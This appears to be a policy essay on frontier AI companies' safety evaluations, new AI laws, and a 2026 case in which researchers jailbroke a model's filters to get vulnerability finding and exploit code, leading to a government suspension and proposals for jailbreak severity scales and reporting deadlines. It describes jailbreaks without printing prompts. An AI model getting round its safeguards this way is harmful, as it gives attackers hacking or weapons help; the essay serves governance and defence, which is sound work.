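Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety work, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies published strong test results and then declared their models safe without explaining why. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make biological weapons, but it didn't say why these results fell short of its threshold or what result would have crossed it.

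Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no dangerous abilities in this area, but published only six multiple-choice results, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic didn't give Claude Opus 4's score on three simulated networks, and said only that its performance was "generally higher" than that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had passed two of the three.

Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies weren't getting the best performance out of their models. He had several examples:

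- Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. METR had got 0.51 from the same model.
- Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the result on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind changed its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

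He chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how large the error usually is. Anthropic also warned that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, though Meta's tests hadn't been good enough to show that. Still, errors of this size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

Whether developers should count several attempts at a task depends on the threat. Anthropic once planned to give models ten tries at each task and count a single success as a pass. A model with a 10% chance per try would then pass about 65% of the time. The rule makes sense if the attacker can tell which attempt worked, as hackers usually can. It is less suitable for a novice in a laboratory, because they may spend weeks finding out that the first set of instructions was wrong.

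In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and said that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities was low, and it began to track such gaps in its testing.

Anthropic's answer to the complaint about missing pass marks is that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In 2024 it therefore stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It now requires an argument based on all the evidence, and its Risk Reports must explain the remaining risk from each threat and why the benefits justify it.

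This meets the demand for an explanation but still doesn't tell outsiders what would change the company's mind. A developer could publish a default response before testing and still keep its flexibility. For example, it might say that it will limit a model to vetted users if the model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in more than 10% of runs. It could override the default if the test proved faulty, as long as it explained why. Outsiders would then at least know when the developer had departed from its plan.

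The critique's point about missing pass marks matters less now than it did in 2025, because companies increasingly apply safeguards when they can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so at first with Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this as a general practice.

But companies that stop relying on a model's lack of ability have to rely on their safeguards, and they are no clearer about what counts as a good enough safeguard. Readers get Astra's refusal rate, like o3's biology scores, without a standard to compare it with. The original complaint also still applies whenever a company says a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required "more subjective"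 assessments than it would like.

Outside reviewers could check such judgements, but Anthropic requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. A report on a model that was dangerous only in biology could therefore receive no full external review, even though its most important evidence would probably be too sensitive to publish.

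Stein-Perlman doubted that test results affected companies' decisions much. Astra is some evidence against this, because OpenAI delayed work on a valuable model and described the delays as very costly. But it released the model within a month, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build and a rival was about to launch.

### What the law requires

Developers wrote their frameworks voluntarily, but GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they use their risk assessments to choose safeguards, and how they review those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model.

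The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough, so a company can break it by ignoring its own framework but not simply by writing a weak one. This gives companies a reason to promise less. However, a company can't quietly abandon a promise, because it must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and also summarises how the company follows the EU's code of practice. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, so the law has widened the range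 of risks the company has to consider. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before release.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under OpenAI's framework, the company will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, but it has to document its reasons and the conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

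OpenAI also has to reassess a model covered by the Act if it has good reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or further training. Every six months, it checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The exception for an upcoming release avoids duplicate work, but it makes less sense if the old model stays in service, since attackers can still use it.

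New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

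## How should a safeguard failure be graded and acted on?

Frontier AI frameworks mainly govern what developers do before releasing a model. After the release, somebody will probably find a way past the safeguards, and the developer has to decide whether to make a small adjustment or shut the model down. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. That same month, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and Anthropic ended up switching off its leading model for every customer.

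### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Most of the dates and times below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

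| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| June 11 | Amazon told administration officials about the jailbreak, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposed export controls at about 5:20 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm |
| June 26 | The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
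| June 30 | The department withdrew the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The two sides describe June 12 differently. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

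The department's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never claimed that giving someone access to an AI model was an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

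News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter cited the legal powers behind the restrictions but didn't explain why they were necessary. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress at a July hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

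### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and "non-universal" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It later reported that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

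White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's side in a post on X. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks found it hard to see a bypass of the controls on a cyberweapon as anything but serious.

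Sacks judged the jailbreak by the abilities that the safeguards are meant to restrict, while Anthropic judged it by what Amazon had obtained. Anthropic had the better evidence about the jailbreak itself. But a small gap in the safeguards can lead to a larger one, so the administration had reason to worry about what else might get through. Testing variations of the technique on Fable 5 and other models would have helped to show whether anything else could. Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence together only after the shutdown.

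The government may also have had a more urgent reason to act. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks. If officials had good evidence of hostile use, that would have justified a quick response even to a fairly minor jailbreak.

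Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders. She also noted that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws or flaws they had planted. The experiment was therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 would help attackers find new flaws in real software. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

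About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They said Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic, however, says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of how serious this jailbreak was.

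Testers had already found a possibly more serious weakness, but Amazon's finding was the one that led to the shutdown. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak by Britain's AISI. The institute got it working within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

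### What changed by June 30

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how well the filter would stop other techniques. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was partly right about the drawbacks of a fix. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, it's hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown.

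In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or if circumstances change.

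Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. These promises should make the next disagreement easier to investigate, but they don't set how serious a jailbreak must be before the government can act.

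### Anthropic's severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with feedback from partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. These partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer grades a jailbreak by scoring it on four axes.

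| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | Output as good as an expert's, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
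| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person reports it and keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer grades the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off the safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

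The reviewer can then raise the level but never lower it. The reviewer may raise it because the model has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The level can also go up if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's jailbreak would have been graded CJS-0 because other models could do the same things. That grade favours Anthropic, which drafted the scale, although Amazon also took part. But Moussouris thought nobody could properly fix the behaviour, and the lack of a quick fix is one of the listed reasons for raising a grade. It is unclear whether a reviewer can raise a CJS-0 once scoring has stopped. Officials and Anthropic could therefore have used this scale in June and still disagreed.

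Giving the axes equal weight is also questionable. If each ran from 0 to 4, a widely known trick that gives attackers little help could score 1, 1, 4 and 4, and an obscure method that makes experts much more dangerous could score 4, 4, 1 and 1. Both would get the same total. A reviewer could raise the obscure method's grade, but only by relying on the judgement that the scores were supposed to make more consistent.

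The scale may also underrate help for beginners, because it gives the highest capability scores to jailbreaks that help experts. That makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but beginners far outnumber experts, and RAND's trial with Claude Code suggested that AI agents can now do some of the work that beginners lack the skill to do themselves.

### When the same behaviour drops to zero

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, lets attackers run almost any code on an affected machine.

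If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the other three axes would have added to the score. If somebody used the same jailbreak on the same model today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would be graded CJS-0.

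Log4Shell is still dangerous on machines that nobody has updated. Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate a flaw's severity, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. The CVSS score below comes from IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* and the EPSS estimate from Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*.

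| Measure | What it rates | Result for Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity of the flaw | 10 out of 10 |
| EPSS | Chance of exploitation within 30 days | 97.6% in February 2024 |
| CJS | Severity of a jailbreak that finds the flaw | Higher in December 2021, CJS-0 today |

A CJS-0 grade therefore means the jailbreak adds nothing, even if the flaw is still causing a lot of damage. This grading is a reasonable way to decide whether to shut down a model, since attackers would still have the information after a shutdown.

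But developers could abuse this baseline, as they could any standard based on marginal risk. Several companies could each dismiss a jailbreak because the others' models would give the same help. Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5 even included its own older models. To limit this, reviewers could publish a dated list of the tools in the baseline and separately record how much harm the jailbroken model's answer could do. They should also count a rival model only if attackers can get that help from it with its safeguards in place.

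### Other ways to score a jailbreak

In June, before Anthropic published its draft scale, CNAS proposed its own four axes: universality (how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on), depth (whether it still works in long tasks), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting help is), and diffusion (how many people can obtain it).

The Frontier Model Forum's scale, from November, is modelled on CVSS. Ferreira reports that it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

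| Proposal | Danger of the help | Range of uses | Ease of getting and using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization, discoverability |
| CNAS | Unlocks | Universality, depth | Diffusion |
| Frontier Model Forum | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment |

The similarity between the Forum's and Anthropic's proposals isn't strong evidence that they chose the right factors, because many of the same companies were involved. CNAS's depth axis would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale, because a jailbreak that works for one question helps an attacker much less than one that keeps working while an agent breaks into a network.

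0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier system that gives a jailbreak a higher score if it works on more models and more companies' products. On Anthropic's scale, the score can be lower if the same help is widely available. Anthropic's approach is better for deciding whether to restrict one model, and 0DIN's for deciding how many companies to warn.

### Lessons from software security

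CVSS gave software companies and their customers a common way to describe the severity of flaws, but many organisations also used it to decide what to fix first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* has a base score for the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and between users, and separate measures for current threats and the user's own systems. Organisations that look only at the base score don't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether their own machines are exposed.

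Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, attackers will exploit 50 of them, and 400 have high CVSS scores. If severity doesn't predict exploitation, fixing those 400 will include about 20 of the 50. With EPSS, the company could fix as many of the exploited flaws by fixing only about 50 in total.

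EPSS doesn't account for how important a machine is to its owner. Security teams therefore also use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree with questions such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they can automate the attack. The answers lead to an action instead of a number. CISA has now replaced the CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC.

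An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of which jailbreaks attackers actually use. Most of those records are in AI companies' private logs, so the companies would have to share them. Until then, how easy a jailbreak is to find and weaponize can serve as a rough substitute. An equivalent of SSVC would be easier to build. Its criteria could be whether anyone is using the jailbreak, whether it gives help that attackers can't get elsewhere, and whether the developer can block it without cutting off many legitimate users.

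A developer can fix a jailbreak for everyone on its own service at once, whereas thousands of organisations may each have to repair a software flaw. Short deadlines are therefore more realistic for jailbreaks. For downloadable models, a grading system can only help the developer decide what to do before release.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can grade a jailbreak only if somebody reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that only OpenAI and Anthropic provide concrete routes for doing so, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

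For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to apply to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies grade the reports by criteria the researchers can't see. The agreements can prevent researchers from publishing their findings even after a fix, and don't clearly allow them to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may also fear acknowledging a report because doing so could help someone sue them later.

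Anthropic's newer programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay reporters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension.

Some secrecy is justified, because someone could use a published jailbreak to get weapons information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers. But they want researchers to be free to describe the problem in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to inform governments and other affected companies at any time. They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Barton-Cooper and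 Gleave look for jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit from clearer rules and rewards, but so would developers that want to hear about a problem before it appears online.

A policy researcher quoted by Nolan warned that the Fable 5 case might discourage companies from being open with the government. If a report can lead to a worldwide shutdown within a day, a developer has more reason to play down what it finds.

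### Who assigns the grade?

The developer can act fastest, but a high severity grade damages its reputation and may cost it sales. Other companies aren't neutral either. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and makes its own AI models.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce the attack and its variations, test other models, and grade the severity. Both agencies have access to classified intelligence and don't sell AI, but the government had its own quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Axios reported that an official also objected to Anthropic's choice of Moussouris because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said an agreement might simply require an "attitude fix" by Anthropic, which isn't a standard a company can prepare for.

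Resilient Cyber would give the scale to an established standards body such as OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. A standards body can maintain the definitions, but it would need a lot more staff and secure facilities to grade urgent cases itself.

It is probably best for the developer to assign a provisional grade and for an independent clearinghouse to check it. Government agencies could contribute evidence of hostile use and keep the final decision on any legal restriction. The clearinghouse should publish the grade and the main reasons for it, but not the prompts. Before anyone attaches deadlines to the levels, several teams should separately grade the same set of old jailbreaks. If their grades often differ by two levels, the scale isn't ready for deadlines.

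Either side should be able to appeal to specialists who work for neither. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest requiring a developer's leadership to approve any decision to override such a review, and publishing statistics on how often this happens. The same rule would be useful for officials who want to raise a grade.

### What deadline should each level carry?

Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Protections that start only then will come too late for the first victims. The promise also includes no time limit for confirming severity.

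Software security offers some precedents for deadlines. For instance, anpa1200, in *Quick Reference Cheatsheet*, a personal guide to CVSS, recommends fixing flaws within 7, 30 or 90 days, depending on their score. Jailbreaks of hosted models need shorter deadlines at the top of the scale, because an attacker may need only hours to use one. A reasonable starting point for hacking jailbreaks might be:

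| Level | Default action | Deadline after a credible report |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-4 | Block the affected kinds of request, or suspend public access if that doesn't work | 24 hours |
| CJS-3 | Fix the jailbreak or limit the affected abilities to vetted users | 7 days |
| CJS-2 | Fix it and check for variations | 30 days |
| CJS-1 | Include a fix in a regular update | 90 days |
| CJS-0 | Record it and grade it again if the facts change | None |

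These figures are only a proposal, and developers would need to test them in exercises. The time limit should start when the failure is reported, or a company could gain time by grading slowly. If the two sides disagree, the developer could apply the stricter temporary measure for up to three days while independent reviewers run the same test on other models. In June, this might have meant sending more of Fable 5's coding requests to a weaker model, which would have inconvenienced many programmers but kept Fable 5 available for everything else.

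A deadline also has to suit the kind of harm. The one-month deadline in Clymer and colleagues' safety case might be short enough for some biological threats, but not for an exploit that an attacker can use the day they get it.
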